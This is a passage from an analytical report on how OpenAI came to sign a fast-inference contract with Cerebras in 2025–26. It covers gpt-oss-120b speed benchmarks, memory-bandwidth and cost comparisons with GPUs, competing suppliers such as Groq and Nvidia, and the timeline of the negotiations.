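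Cerebras still did not list, and it withdrew the filing on October 3, 2025, without having set a price (Renaissance Capital, *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO*, 2025). Earlier that week it had raised $1.1 billion from private investors, who valued it at $8.1 billion. Fortune (2026) links the delay and withdrawal to the scrutiny Cerebras faced, but the CFIUS problem was over by October. A simpler explanation is that Cerebras had just raised more privately than the $800 million Renaissance Capital expected from the share sale. Its published accounts were also more than a year old and showed a company with essentially one customer.

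Feldman says Cerebras was already talking to OpenAI when it withdrew its IPO filing. A large contract with OpenAI would make Cerebras much easier to sell to investors, so Feldman had a reason to wait, but there is no direct evidence that the talks affected the decision. Cerebras filed confidentially again on December 22, 2025, the month it signed with OpenAI, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026).

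### Did the two companies stay in contact?

In its January 2026 announcement, Cerebras called the partnership "a decade in the making." It wrote that the teams had met frequently since 2017, "sharing research, early work, and a common belief" that model growth and hardware design would one day have to come together. Cerebras did not name any project, paper, test or person at the meetings.

The only dated report of contact between the two companies in this period is a Wired article from August 2021. Feldman told the magazine that Cerebras had talked to engineers at OpenAI and had learned from them that "GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years.

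Feldman mentioned the conversations more than four years before there was a contract to promote, which is good evidence that they took place. But his account is poor evidence that Cerebras knew much about OpenAI's plans. One hundred trillion parameters would have made GPT-4 about 600 times the size of GPT-3. Altman later contradicted the figure, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, only 19 months after the article. The engineers may have been speculating, Feldman may have misunderstood them, or OpenAI may have changed its mind. Cerebras also had a reason to promote the number, because it was advertising a system for models of up to 120 trillion parameters.

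In the same article, Altman, who had invested in Cerebras, said he thought AI developers could "make much more progress on current hardware," though it would be great if Cerebras's hardware were even more capable. His investment gave the companies a personal connection, but he didn't mention any joint work or any plan for OpenAI to use the machines.

In 2023, Reuters cited a source who said that OpenAI had gone as far as due diligence on a chip company it might buy, but Reuters could not find out which company or when. It could have been Cerebras, either in 2017, when due diligence on Cerebras was on Sutskever's agenda, or in a later round of talks. It could equally have been Rain or a company that nobody has connected with OpenAI. The report therefore doesn't establish any contact with Cerebras after 2017.

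Cerebras claimed only that the two companies had met and exchanged research and early work, but some journalists have read more into its statement. eWeek's *OpenAI's $10B Cerebras Deal Promises 15x Faster AI Speed* reported that Cerebras had confirmed the companies had been "collaborating behind the scenes since 2017." Feldman's 2021 remark is evidence that they met, but not of how often. The exchange of research rests on Cerebras's word alone. No joint project, paper or test from 2018 to mid-2025 appears to be public, though confidential tests would leave no public trace.

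However, Feldman's later account makes a long technical collaboration less likely. According to Podcast Digest, he recalled that Altman called him in the summer of 2025, and that OpenAI's engineers then tested the systems and reacted with "whoa, we understand now." Engineers who had worked closely with Cerebras for eight years would probably not have been so surprised.

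## What did Cerebras show with OpenAI's open-weight models in August 2025?

Cerebras showed that its chips could run a capable OpenAI model at about 3,000 tokens per second, roughly 15 times as fast as the leading GPU service then. According to Feldman, the demonstration led to the talks that produced the 2026 contract. Some press reports say the chips were also more efficient than GPUs, but the demonstration didn't test efficiency, and later prices suggest that GPUs can produce the same tokens for much less money.

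### The release and the first measurements

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may download and run. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI rated the larger model nearly equal to o4-mini, one of its paid models, on core reasoning tests.

Cerebras offered gpt-oss-120b on its cloud the day OpenAI released it. The company reported a speed of 3,000 tokens per second (Cerebras, 2025) and charged 25 cents per million input tokens and 69 cents per million output tokens. According to its press release, this was the first time an OpenAI model had run in full on wafer-scale hardware. Cerebras had no part in training the model, for which OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

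A day later, Cerebras (2025) published two outside measurements. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to competing AI providers, recorded 3,045 tokens per second, 15 times the speed of "the leading GPU cloud." Cerebras didn't name that cloud, but the ratio implies a speed of about 200 tokens per second. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded 2,700 tokens per second and a wait of 0.28 seconds for the first token.

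That difference matters for a reasoning model because its output can be long. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b generated more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on average. Generating 20,000 tokens takes 100 seconds at 200 tokens per second and less than seven seconds at 3,000.

A provider can gain speed by rounding a model's parameters more coarsely, which makes its answers worse. Cerebras does not seem to have done this at launch. Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 AIME problems 32 times on each provider's version of gpt-oss-120b, and a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison shows Cerebras tied for first place with a median score of 93.3%. Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%. Cerebras did less well on a broader accuracy test in late 2026, when its version scored 92% of the reference result and several GPU providers matched it.

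Feldman also said at a press conference that gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras was about 55 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 60 times less expensive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025). This is a poor test of the chips because it compares two different models. Any company could download gpt-oss for free and run it on a single GPU, so GPU hosts could also sell its tokens for far less than Anthropic charged for Opus 4.

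### What the two companies did together

Cerebras's engineers almost certainly had access to gpt-oss-120b before its release on August 5. Cerebras must translate a model with its own compiler before the wafer can run it, and it had this one working for customers on the day of release. Its press release, Cerebras (2025), also quoted Dmitry Pimenov, a product lead at OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Groq, another maker of AI chips, to optimize the open-weight models' performance on their hardware, but it didn't describe the work or say when it took place.

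In early August, Cerebras was one of several hardware companies that OpenAI was helping. NVIDIA also said that its engineers had "partnered closely with OpenAI" to have the models ready on the first day.

Some evidence suggests that the contact continued. On August 28, Cerebras and Core42, a G42 company, announced that they would offer the model through Core42's cloud. The announcement included a supporting quote from OpenAI's head of infrastructure, Trevor Cai. In January 2026, Feldman told CNBC that the companies had spent the last couple of months making sure the gpt-oss models ran perfectly on Cerebras's processors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026). He said the engineers' conversations during that work led to a term sheet just before Thanksgiving. But a couple of months before January is around Thanksgiving,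 so he was probably speaking loosely about when the work began. Most likely, the companies prepared the model before its release and kept tuning it afterward.

### The "up to 15 times faster" claim

The figure of 15 was fair for August 2025 but was soon out of date. Most providers were running gpt-oss-120b on H100s at 100 to 300 tokens per second that August, according to Cerebras' *OpenAI GPT-OSS 120B Benchmarked* (2025), published in November. By November, the cloud company Baseten had reached 650 tokens per second on eight of Nvidia's newer GB200 GPUs, and Cerebras itself put its lead at "almost 5x."

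Later measurements come from two Artificial Analysis pages that track the model's providers, *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* for April 2026 and *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* for August.

| Date | Cerebras, tokens per second | Fastest rival in the comparison | Cerebras's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3,045 | Unnamed GPU cloud, about 200 | 15 times |
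| November 2025 | About 3,000 | Baseten, 650 | 4.6 times |
| April 2026 | 1,652 | Eigen AI, 681 | 2.4 times |
| August 2026 | 1,851 | SambaNova, 710 | 2.6 times |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Artificial Analysis had switched its standard test to prompts of 10,000 tokens, which may explain part of the fall in Cerebras's speed. SambaNova also makes its own chips, so the last row is not a comparison with GPUs. The size of Cerebras's lead also depends on the rival chosen. In August 2026, Cerebras was still about ten times as fast as the median of the other 16 providers with a measured speed.

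When Cerebras announced the OpenAI deal in January 2026, it still advertised responses "up to 15× faster than GPU-based systems," although it had put the lead at fivefold in its own article two months earlier. It added in a footnote that results vary with the workload, configuration, date and model. The May prospectus slightly narrows the claim to a comparison with "leading GPU-based solutions" on leading open-source models. The words "up to" make the claim hard to disprove, since some model may still show a fifteenfold gap, but for gpt-oss-120b against the best GPU service, the figure was out of date by November 2025.

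### How a chip writes a token

To generate one token of an answer, a chip running gpt-oss-120b goes through these steps, which follow from the design in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

1. It converts the latest token into a list of 2,880 numbers.
2. It puts the list through 36 layers of calculation, one after another. Each layer first relates the token to earlier ones, using stored notes on them that engineers call the key-value cache.
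3. Each layer then scores 128 blocks of parameters, known as experts, and uses only the best four. The chip reads those four from memory and leaves the other 124 alone.
4. After the last layer, it scores every token in the model's vocabulary, picks one and starts again.

Choosing experts greatly reduces the computation, because only 5.13 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters are active for any one token. But a GPU still has to fetch those 5.13 billion from memory each time. It doesn't have enough room to keep them beside its calculating units, and the next token will probably need different experts anyway.

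The speed for a single user therefore can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the data the chip reads per token. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, 5.13 billion parameters take up about 2.6 gigabytes. This is a low estimate, because OpenAI compressed only the experts, and those take up 4.25 bits per parameter. If the remaining parameters take up 16 bits each, which fits the size of the published file, the chip has to read about 5 gigabytes per token.

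GPUs keep a model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. The WSE-3's built-in memory, a type called SRAM, is much faster. Cerebras says the WSE-3's memory bandwidth is 21,000 terabytes per second, 2,625 times that of Nvidia's B200. That implies 8 terabytes per second for the B200.

| | Nvidia B200 | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per second | 8 terabytes | 21,000 terabytes |
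| Ceiling at 2.6 gigabytes per token | About 3,100 tokens per second | About 8.1 million |
| Ceiling at 5 gigabytes per token | About 1,600 tokens per second | About 4.2 million |

These ceilings assume that the chip reads the parameters once for every token. Speculative decoding can exceed them. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so one reading of the parameters can yield more than one token. Baseten used this technique to reach 650 tokens per second.

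### Why the real speeds are so much lower

No system comes close to 4 million tokens per second. At 3,000 tokens per second, the Cerebras system spends 333 microseconds on each token. Reading 5 gigabytes at the wafer's full bandwidth would take about a quarter of a microsecond. The arithmetic would take another 0.7 microseconds, since a token needs roughly two operations per active parameter, or 10 billion in all, and Xie and colleagues put the WSE-3's realistic capacity at 15.6 quadrillion operations per second. More than 99% of the time must therefore go on something else.

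Much of it is probably time spent waiting. The layers have to run in order, and within each layer the cores must pass results across the wafer before the next calculation. The 21 petabytes per second is also a total for all 900,000 cores reading at once. How much of that is available for one user's token depends on how Cerebras spreads the layers and experts over the cores. Moving results between wafers adds more delay, and the speed a customer measures also reflects sharing the machine with other users.

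GPUs lose time in a similar way. Baseten's eight GPUs had a combined bandwidth of about 64 terabytes per second, enough in theory for 12,800 tokens per second at 5 gigabytes per token. They reached about 5% of that, even with speculative decoding. Baseten had split every layer across the eight GPUs, so they had to exchange partial results repeatedly to produce each token.

Memory bandwidth, the usual explanation for Cerebras's speed, accounts for only part of it. If speed depended only on bandwidth, the wafer would have been thousands of times faster than one B200 instead of five or 15 times faster than a GPU service. Keeping the communication on one piece of silicon, or nearly so, probably matters at least as much for this model. Cerebras's founders make the same argument in the prospectus, where they call AI "a communication-bound problem."

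Bandwidth matters more for models that use all their parameters for every token. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A single B200 with enough memory to hold them could generate at most 57 tokens per second for one user. gpt-oss-120b uses far fewer parameters per token, which made it a fairly easy model for GPUs, so Cerebras's 15-fold lead on it was impressive.

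### What the design costs

SRAM takes up about half the area of a WSE-3 but holds only 44 gigabytes. A Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's recent GPUs, has 288 gigabytes of HBM in a single package.

The gpt-oss-120b file is about 65 gigabytes. It fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU but needs at least two Cerebras wafers, even if Cerebras stores it in OpenAI's compressed form. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would need six wafers.

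Memory also limits how many people a system can serve at once, since every conversation needs its own key-value cache. The cache for a conversation of the maximum length, about 131,000 tokens, takes up 4.8 gigabytes, based on the dimensions in the model card and assuming 16-bit numbers. Two wafers holding the compressed model have 23 gigabytes to spare, enough for four such conversations or about 60 of 10,000 tokens each. One Blackwell Ultra would have room for 46 at the maximum length. Cerebras can use more wafers or store caches in a separate server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, but bringing them back from the server takes time.

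Keeping the parameters outside the wafer and fetching them when needed would not solve this, because the connection is far too slow. Xie and colleagues give the bandwidth in and out of the wafer as 150 gigabytes per second, a sixth of the bandwidth between one Blackwell GPU and its neighbors. At that rate, fetching 5 gigabytes per token would limit the system to 30 tokens per second, slower than most GPU services. The MemoryX unit that Cerebras was selling in 2021 is therefore unsuitable for fast inference.

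Cerebras gives each wafer some of the model's layers and sends only the intermediate results from one wafer to the next. For gpt-oss-120b, these are 2,880 numbers per token, or about 6 kilobytes, which the narrow connection between wafers can carry easily. But each crossing adds a fixed delay, and a bigger model needs more crossings. A bigger model also needs more users to keep the wafers busy, because while a token is on the second wafer, the first sits idle unless it is processing another user's token.

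Adding faster connections to the outside is difficult because the 84 rectangles that make up the chip must be identical for the wiring between them to work. Only the rectangles at the edge could use the extra connections, but every rectangle would have to include them, wasting space in the middle. Memory is also hard to add because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking with newer manufacturing processes. Capacity per wafer rose from 18 gigabytes in the first generation to 40 in the second and 44 in the third.

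Because of these limits, gpt-oss-120b was close to the largest model Cerebras routinely sold. Xie and colleagues reported that in May 2026 it was still the largest model in full production on the company's public cloud, though Cerebras offered previews of models with up to 355 billion parameters. They also estimated that the 24 Cerebras systems needed for one configuration of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would cost as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. The GPUs would be slower for each user but could serve many more users.

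### Faster or more efficient?

GPUs are good at serving many users because once a GPU has fetched an expert from memory, it can apply that expert to the tokens of every request that needs it. Each user waits longer, but total output rises. Nvidia expected a rack of 72 GPUs to generate 1.5 million tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b, enough for about 50,000 people at 30 tokens per second each.

That was a forecast by the seller, but independent tests also support it. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* reports that in June 2026 one B200 processed 44,489 tokens per second while generating 50 per second for each user, at a cost of about 1.1 cents per million tokens. The total appears to include the prompts, which were eight times as long as the answers. If so, about 5,000 of the tokens processed each second were answer tokens, and the GPU was serving roughly 100 users at once.

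No equivalent public figure exists for a Cerebras wafer, so prices are the best available comparison. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives the average time and cost per task from the firm's standard tests in late 2026.

| Provider | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | $0.76 |
| Microsoft Azure | 3.8 | $0.35 |
| Crusoe | 4.8 | $0.12 |
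| CoreWeave | 10.5 | $0.07 |

Cerebras was the fastest of the 15 providers and also the most expensive. It was about five times as fast as Crusoe and charged about six times as much. Any of these companies may have been selling at a loss or at a large markup, so their prices may not reflect their costs. CoreWeave's price was low, but almost 13% of requests to it failed. Still, it would be odd for Cerebras to charge ten times as much as the cheapest provider if its machines were much cheaper to run per token.

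In 2025, Cerebras claimed 8.4 times better "price-performance" than the median GPU cloud. It calculated this by dividing speed by price, counting its service as 16 times as fast and almost twice as expensive. That may be a sensible measure for a programmer waiting at a screen, but a company processing a million documents overnight would pay almost twice as much for speed it doesn't need.

Reuters blurred the distinction between speed and efficiency in January 2026. Its story, which ThePrint carried as *OpenAI to buy 750 MW of computing power from chipmaker Cerebras* (2026), says the talks began after Cerebras demonstrated that OpenAI's open models "could run more efficiently on its chips than on traditional GPUs." The reporters were paraphrasing Feldman, and it's unclear whether the passage refers to the public launch or to a private test. insideHPC's *Cerebras Scores $10B Deal with OpenAI*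 repeats a Wall Street Journal passage about OpenAI's search for "cheaper and more efficient alternatives" to Nvidia's chips, which makes Cerebras sound like one of them. But the video Feldman played for the Journal showed chatbots answering faster, and none of the published August 2025 results measured electricity use.

"More efficient" could be right at high speeds, where Xie and colleagues argue that SRAM-based machines can serve more users than GPUs can, and can reach speeds that GPUs can't. A GPU is very hard to beat on cost at 50 tokens per second per user, but there may be no GPU system that reaches 2,000. Whether Cerebras was an efficient choice for OpenAI therefore depended on how much OpenAI valued the extra speed.

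## Why did OpenAI want a separate supplier for fast answers?

OpenAI wanted speed mainly for programming and for AI agents, which generate long outputs while a customer waits. GPUs can answer each user faster only by serving fewer users at once, so it made sense to buy different machines for these uses. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity and wanted to depend less on Nvidia, but the Cerebras order was too small to help much with either.

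### A shortage of computing capacity

At the time of the deal, OpenAI had well over 900 million weekly users, and its leaders had repeatedly complained of a "severe shortage" of computing resources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems*. Sachin Katti told The Wall Street Journal that "the biggest predictor of OpenAI revenue is how much compute is there," and said that compute and revenue had both tripled in each of the past two years. The Information reported that in 2026 OpenAI executives presented access to computing power to investors as the only limit on revenue growth.

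Katti's figures don't show whether more computing capacity raised revenue, because the two would also rise together if OpenAI simply spent its growing income on more chips. The executives were also raising money to pay for chips, which gave them a reason to tell investors that more chips would bring in more revenue. But the shortage was real. Altman had complained about a lack of GPUs since 2023, and Feldman recalls him saying in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had been "trying so hard just to keep up with demand" and now saw the importance of fast inference. That quotation comes from Podcast Digest's machine-written summary, so the wording may be inexact. If it is roughly right, the shortage had kept OpenAI from focusing on speed earlier.

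A shortage of computers explains why OpenAI would buy more capacity, but not why it would buy from Cerebras. A GPU can serve many more people at ordinary speeds, so if OpenAI had only wanted to keep up with ChatGPT's growth, it would have ordered GPUs. The Cerebras capacity was also due to arrive in stages through 2028, so it would do little to relieve a shortage in 2025.

The shortage did favor Cerebras in two ways. Its chips don't use the high-bandwidth memory that GPUs need, so it could expand production without competing for it. Cerebras would also host the machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which cites The Information, OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers but found that it would have to pay a significant premium to borrow the money. Lenders offered much better terms if a company with stronger credit, such as Oracle,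 signed the lease. This made capacity in another company's data center attractive, whoever made the chips.

### Speed for programmers and agents

The reason OpenAI gave publicly was speed. In its January announcement, it argued that when AI responds in real time, users "do more with it, stay longer ..." Cerebras's founders use almost the same words in their prospectus letter, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence. Neither includes data on how users respond to speed.

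The founders compare fast AI with Google search, where they say even tiny delays made people search less and reduced revenue. The comparison doesn't work very well for ordinary chat, because GPUs already generate text faster than most people read.

Fast answers are especially useful for coding. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug waits for the finished change instead of reading along, then tests it and asks for another. Katti told the Journal that OpenAI was particularly interested in using Cerebras for coding, insideHPC reported. On a call with reporters on January 30, 2026, Altman said that customers using OpenAI's coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work," according to Reuters' *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026). He added that speed mattered less to casual ChatGPT users. These remarks are fairly good evidence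 of his motive, because he could have promoted the deal as an improvement for everyone.

Programmers were a tiny share of OpenAI's users, but they can use a great deal of computing power. In early 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding product, had 1.6 million weekly users, less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million, according to Converge Digest. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI needed new, faster hardware for about 10% of its future inference. Codex's early 2026 users alone would account for that share if each used about 60 times as much computing power as the average ChatGPT user. That is plausible, because an agent that takes twenty steps of 3,000 tokens each generates as much text as 200 chatbot replies of 300 tokens.

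There is some evidence that people will pay for faster coding. Anthropic sold a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that at first generated over 100 tokens per second, compared with about 40 for the standard version. Xie and colleagues believe that this was Anthropic's most profitable product per unit sold and a big reason for its revenue growth in 2026, even though the speed later fell to about 70. This outside estimate suggests that OpenAI was right about demand, but OpenAI can't have relied on it in 2025 because Opus 4.6 came out after the Cerebras deal was signed.

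### Was OpenAI dissatisfied with GPUs?

Eight people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI was unsatisfied with some of Nvidia's latest chips and had been looking for alternatives since 2025. Seven of them said the chips produced answers too slowly for certain kinds of work, such as software development and AI systems communicating with other software. One source said the problem was especially visible in Codex, and that OpenAI staff blamed some of the product's weakness on GPUs.

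All of these people were anonymous, and the claims about Codex and the 10% share come from single sources. But the complaint about speed has seven sources and fits what Altman said on the record three days before the story appeared. It also fits OpenAI's search for chips, which focused on those with a lot of SRAM, the fast built-in memory that Cerebras uses. If OpenAI had only wanted more capacity or a cheaper supplier, it would have had no reason to focus on such expensive memory.

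An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia powered the vast majority of the company's inference fleet and delivered the best performance per dollar. Nvidia told Reuters that customers chose it for "the best performance and total cost of ownership at scale." Neither reply addressed speed for individual users, and both can be true even if programmers found Codex too slow, because GPUs are cheapest to run when they generate each user's answer slowly.

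This trade-off is the best argument for a separate supplier. If OpenAI had sped up its GPUs for programmers, each GPU would have served fewer people, and the cost per answer would have risen. By moving the urgent work to Cerebras, OpenAI could keep its GPUs at a slower, cheaper setting for everyone else. The Information explains the deal similarly, as a strategy of "using different kinds of hardware in a way that reduces its costs." Cerebras could therefore help lower OpenAI's total costs even if tokens cost more to produce on its hardware than on GPUs. Whether it did would depend on how many customers paid extra for speed, and OpenAI has not published those figures.

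Katti described the same idea in OpenAI's announcement of the deal. He said the company wanted a "resilient portfolio" in which each kind of work ran on the hardware that suited it, with Cerebras dedicated to low latency.

Katti was probably describing a plan that others had started. By Feldman's account, the talks with Cerebras began in August 2025 and produced a term sheet in November, the month OpenAI confirmed it had hired Katti from Intel, where he had been chief technology and AI officer. Katti gave up the OpenAI job in October 2026 and stayed on as an adviser, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026). His successor, Uday Ruddarraju, used to run infrastructure at Musk's AI company, xAI.

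### A small order among much larger ones

OpenAI announced three far bigger chip deals in the fall of 2025. The table's details on Nvidia come from OpenAI (2025), and those on the other suppliers come from Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | Announced | Size in gigawatts | Purpose | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | September 2025 | At least 10 | Training and running new models | Letter of intent |
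| AMD | October 2025 | 6 | GPUs as an alternative to Nvidia's | Definitive agreement |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 | AI chips designed by OpenAI | Term sheet |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | 0.75 | Low-latency inference | Signed contract |

On October 28, 2025, Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI was committed to developing 30 gigawatts of computing capacity for $1.4 trillion, according to techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*. That total included the deals with Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Oracle, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025). OpenAI had not yet signed with Cerebras, so the 30 gigawatts may not have included the 750 megawatts from Cerebras. Those 750 megawatts are 2.5% of the total if it included them, and 2.4% of the combined capacity if it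 did not.

But most of the 30 gigawatts was only planned. Of the four deals in the table, only AMD's and Cerebras's were binding contracts when announced, and Cerebras accounts for 11% of the capacity in those two. The Cerebras order is also a larger share of OpenAI's inference capacity than of its total capacity. If Reuters' source was right that OpenAI needed faster hardware for about 10% of its inference, 750 megawatts would be enough for 7.5 gigawatts of total inference. If OpenAI built all 30 gigawatts and used half for inference, it would need 1.5 gigawatts of fast hardware, twice the Cerebras order, and could order the rest from Cerebras or a second supplier.

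The Cerebras deal did little to make OpenAI independent of Nvidia. The AMD order was eight times as large and did much more. OpenAI also kept buying from Nvidia, announcing in early 2026 that it would use 3 gigawatts of inference capacity and 2 gigawatts of training capacity on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, a total nearly seven times what it had ordered from Cerebras.

Still, OpenAI had good reason to want other options in late 2025, because its biggest chip deal was unsettled. Nvidia had said in September that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, and Reuters reported that the companies had expected to complete the deal within weeks. In December, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the companies still had not signed the deal, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was still getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such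 as Microsoft and Oracle, although it wanted to buy directly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that Nvidia would invest nothing like $100 billion in OpenAI's next funding round (heise online, *Tension between Nvidia and OpenAI*), and the company invested $30 billion.

The dates don't support the idea that OpenAI turned to Cerebras because its talks with Nvidia were going badly. Feldman says his talks with OpenAI began in August 2025, a month before Nvidia and OpenAI announced their letter of intent. A person familiar with the Nvidia negotiations gave Reuters almost the opposite explanation, that OpenAI's changing product plans had altered the kind of computing it needed and slowed the talks. OpenAI may also have used Cerebras as a second supplier to strengthen its bargaining position with Nvidia, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

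### Why Cerebras and not Groq?

Groq was the most obvious alternative to Cerebras. It also made SRAM-based chips for fast inference, and OpenAI had worked with both companies to prepare the gpt-oss models. Two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had discussed buying fast inference chips from start-ups including these two. Investors were interested in funding Groq at a valuation of about $14 billion.

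In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay Groq $20 billion for a non-exclusive license to its technology. Techzine reported that Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, and that about 90% of Groq's staff were to move with them. Groq could in principle still have worked with others, but with its chip designers gone, it concentrated on selling cloud software. One of Reuters' sources said the deal ended OpenAI's talks with Groq.

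OpenAI and Cerebras agreed on a term sheet before Thanksgiving, and Nvidia's deal with Groq came in December, so losing Groq cannot be the reason OpenAI chose Cerebras. OpenAI may have wanted both suppliers, or it may have kept talking to Groq in case the Cerebras contract fell through. After December, OpenAI had one fewer alternative if Cerebras raised its price.

The technical argument for Cerebras over Groq was that its wafer-sized chips keep more of a model's traffic on one piece of silicon. Groq's chips are much smaller, so a large model has to run across many of them. NVIDIA's later Groq-based system, the Groq 3 LPX, can hold 256 of the chips in a single rack, joined by direct links. But Cerebras also needs several wafers for a large model, and neither company has published a comparison of the two designs running OpenAI's paid models. According to Feldman, OpenAI's engineers tested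 Cerebras's systems in 2025 and were impressed. It is not known whether they ran the same tests on Groq's.

The other candidates had clearer drawbacks:

- **SambaNova** also sold fast inference on its own chips, but it was a much smaller business. Intel was reportedly in advanced talks to buy it for about $1.6 billion, while Cerebras was seeking money at a valuation of $22 billion.
- **Google** had the TPU, which Reuters credited with helping Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Google was a direct competitor of OpenAI. It competed with Anthropic too, though, and Anthropic used its chips anyway, so rivalry alone would not have ruled this out.
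- **OpenAI's own chip** was not ready. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, discussed the company's first one, Jalapeño, in September 2026 with Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*. OpenAI designed it to combine low latency with high throughput, meaning a large total output for many users, so it could eventually take over some of the work that OpenAI bought Cerebras machines to do.

Cerebras was also still independent, but only because it had turned Nvidia down. According to Reuters, Nvidia approached Cerebras and Groq about a possible acquisition when OpenAI's reservations about Nvidia's chips became clear. If Cerebras had accepted, OpenAI would have had to buy its fast chips from Nvidia, the company it was trying to depend on less.

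### Did Cerebras take the business from Nvidia?

Feldman has claimed that Cerebras took OpenAI's fast-inference business from Nvidia. Nvidia does not seem to have answered him directly, though it gave Reuters a statement about performance and total cost in response to the reports of OpenAI's dissatisfaction.

OpenAI had been running Codex on GPUs. Nvidia's attempt to buy Cerebras and its later $20 billion payment for Groq's technology show that it wanted to keep customers who cared about speed. Karl Freund, an analyst at Cambrian AI Research, told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia was hedging its bets. He suspected that customers were less convinced than Nvidia had hoped by its claims about the economics of GPUs for inference. According to TBPN Digest's *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman* (2026), Feldman went further and presented the Groq deal as proof that fast inference was now a market of its own,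 with Groq in second place.

But OpenAI was adding to its GPUs rather than replacing them, and Nvidia soon won some of the same kind of work. OpenAI had lost its chance to buy from Groq, but in March 2026 SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is working on a top-secret AI inference chip*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI would use a new Nvidia inference processor containing Groq's technology.

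In May 2026, four days after Cerebras went public, Feldman told Bloomberg Intelligence that OpenAI had "only two AI accelerator compute vendors in production today, Cerebras and Nvidia." This is plausible, since AMD was not due to begin deliveries until the second half of the year, but it makes the two suppliers sound more equal than they were. Three months earlier, OpenAI had said that the vast majority of its inference ran on Nvidia's chips. Later in 2026, it chose Nvidia GPUs even for the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6.1 Sol, a service it marketed for its speed.

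## How did the talks become a signed contract?

Feldman says that Altman called him in mid-summer 2025 and that OpenAI's engineers then tried out Cerebras's systems. The two companies signed a term sheet, a short outline of the deal, on November 26 and the full contract on December 24. They announced the deal on January 14, 2026. Securities filings confirm the December contract, but almost everything known about the earlier events comes from what Feldman told interviewers after the deal was public.

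| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of summer 2025 | Altman calls Feldman | Feldman's recollection, May 2026 |
| August 2025 | Talks begin | Feldman's recollection, January 2026 |
| Between the call and November | OpenAI tests Cerebras's systems | Feldman's recollection, May 2026 |
| November 26, 2025 | The companies sign a term sheet | Feldman's recollection, January and May 2026 |
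| December 24, 2025 | They sign the Master Relationship Agreement | Filing for the month, Feldman for the day |
| January 5, 2026 | Cerebras signs a secured promissory note | Filing |
| January 14, 2026 | The companies announce the deal | Company statements |

### A call from Altman

Feldman gave his fullest account on the No Priors podcast in May 2026. When the hosts asked how the deal had come about, he began with a conversation in the "middle of summer." The automatic transcript on Hopper, a podcast service, is missing the first words of his answer, including the other man's name. In a separate summary on Podcast Digest, "Sam" makes the call. The transcript's list of people mentioned also includes Altman, although his name doesn't appear in the surviving text. So OpenAI probably made the first approach in 2025, through its chief executive.

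In the transcript, Feldman recalled that Altman said "for the first time" that OpenAI saw the importance of fast inference. The phrase "for the first time", which the summary omits, suggests that the two men had discussed the subject before and that Altman had not been persuaded. It slightly supports Cerebras's claim that the companies had stayed in touch since 2017, but it also suggests that the contact had not been leading toward an order.

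"A set of trials and some testing" followed the call. Feldman said Cerebras was "so much faster than the competition," so OpenAI evidently had something to compare it with. He didn't name the competitor or give figures, but it may have been Groq or the GPUs OpenAI was already using.

In January, Feldman had told CNBC that the term sheet came out of the engineers' conversations during the gpt-oss work. In his May account, the deal started with Altman. The two accounts can both be true, since Altman could have started the talks and left his engineers to judge the product. But the January version made the deal look like a purely technical choice, while the May version drew attention to Altman, who owned Cerebras shares.

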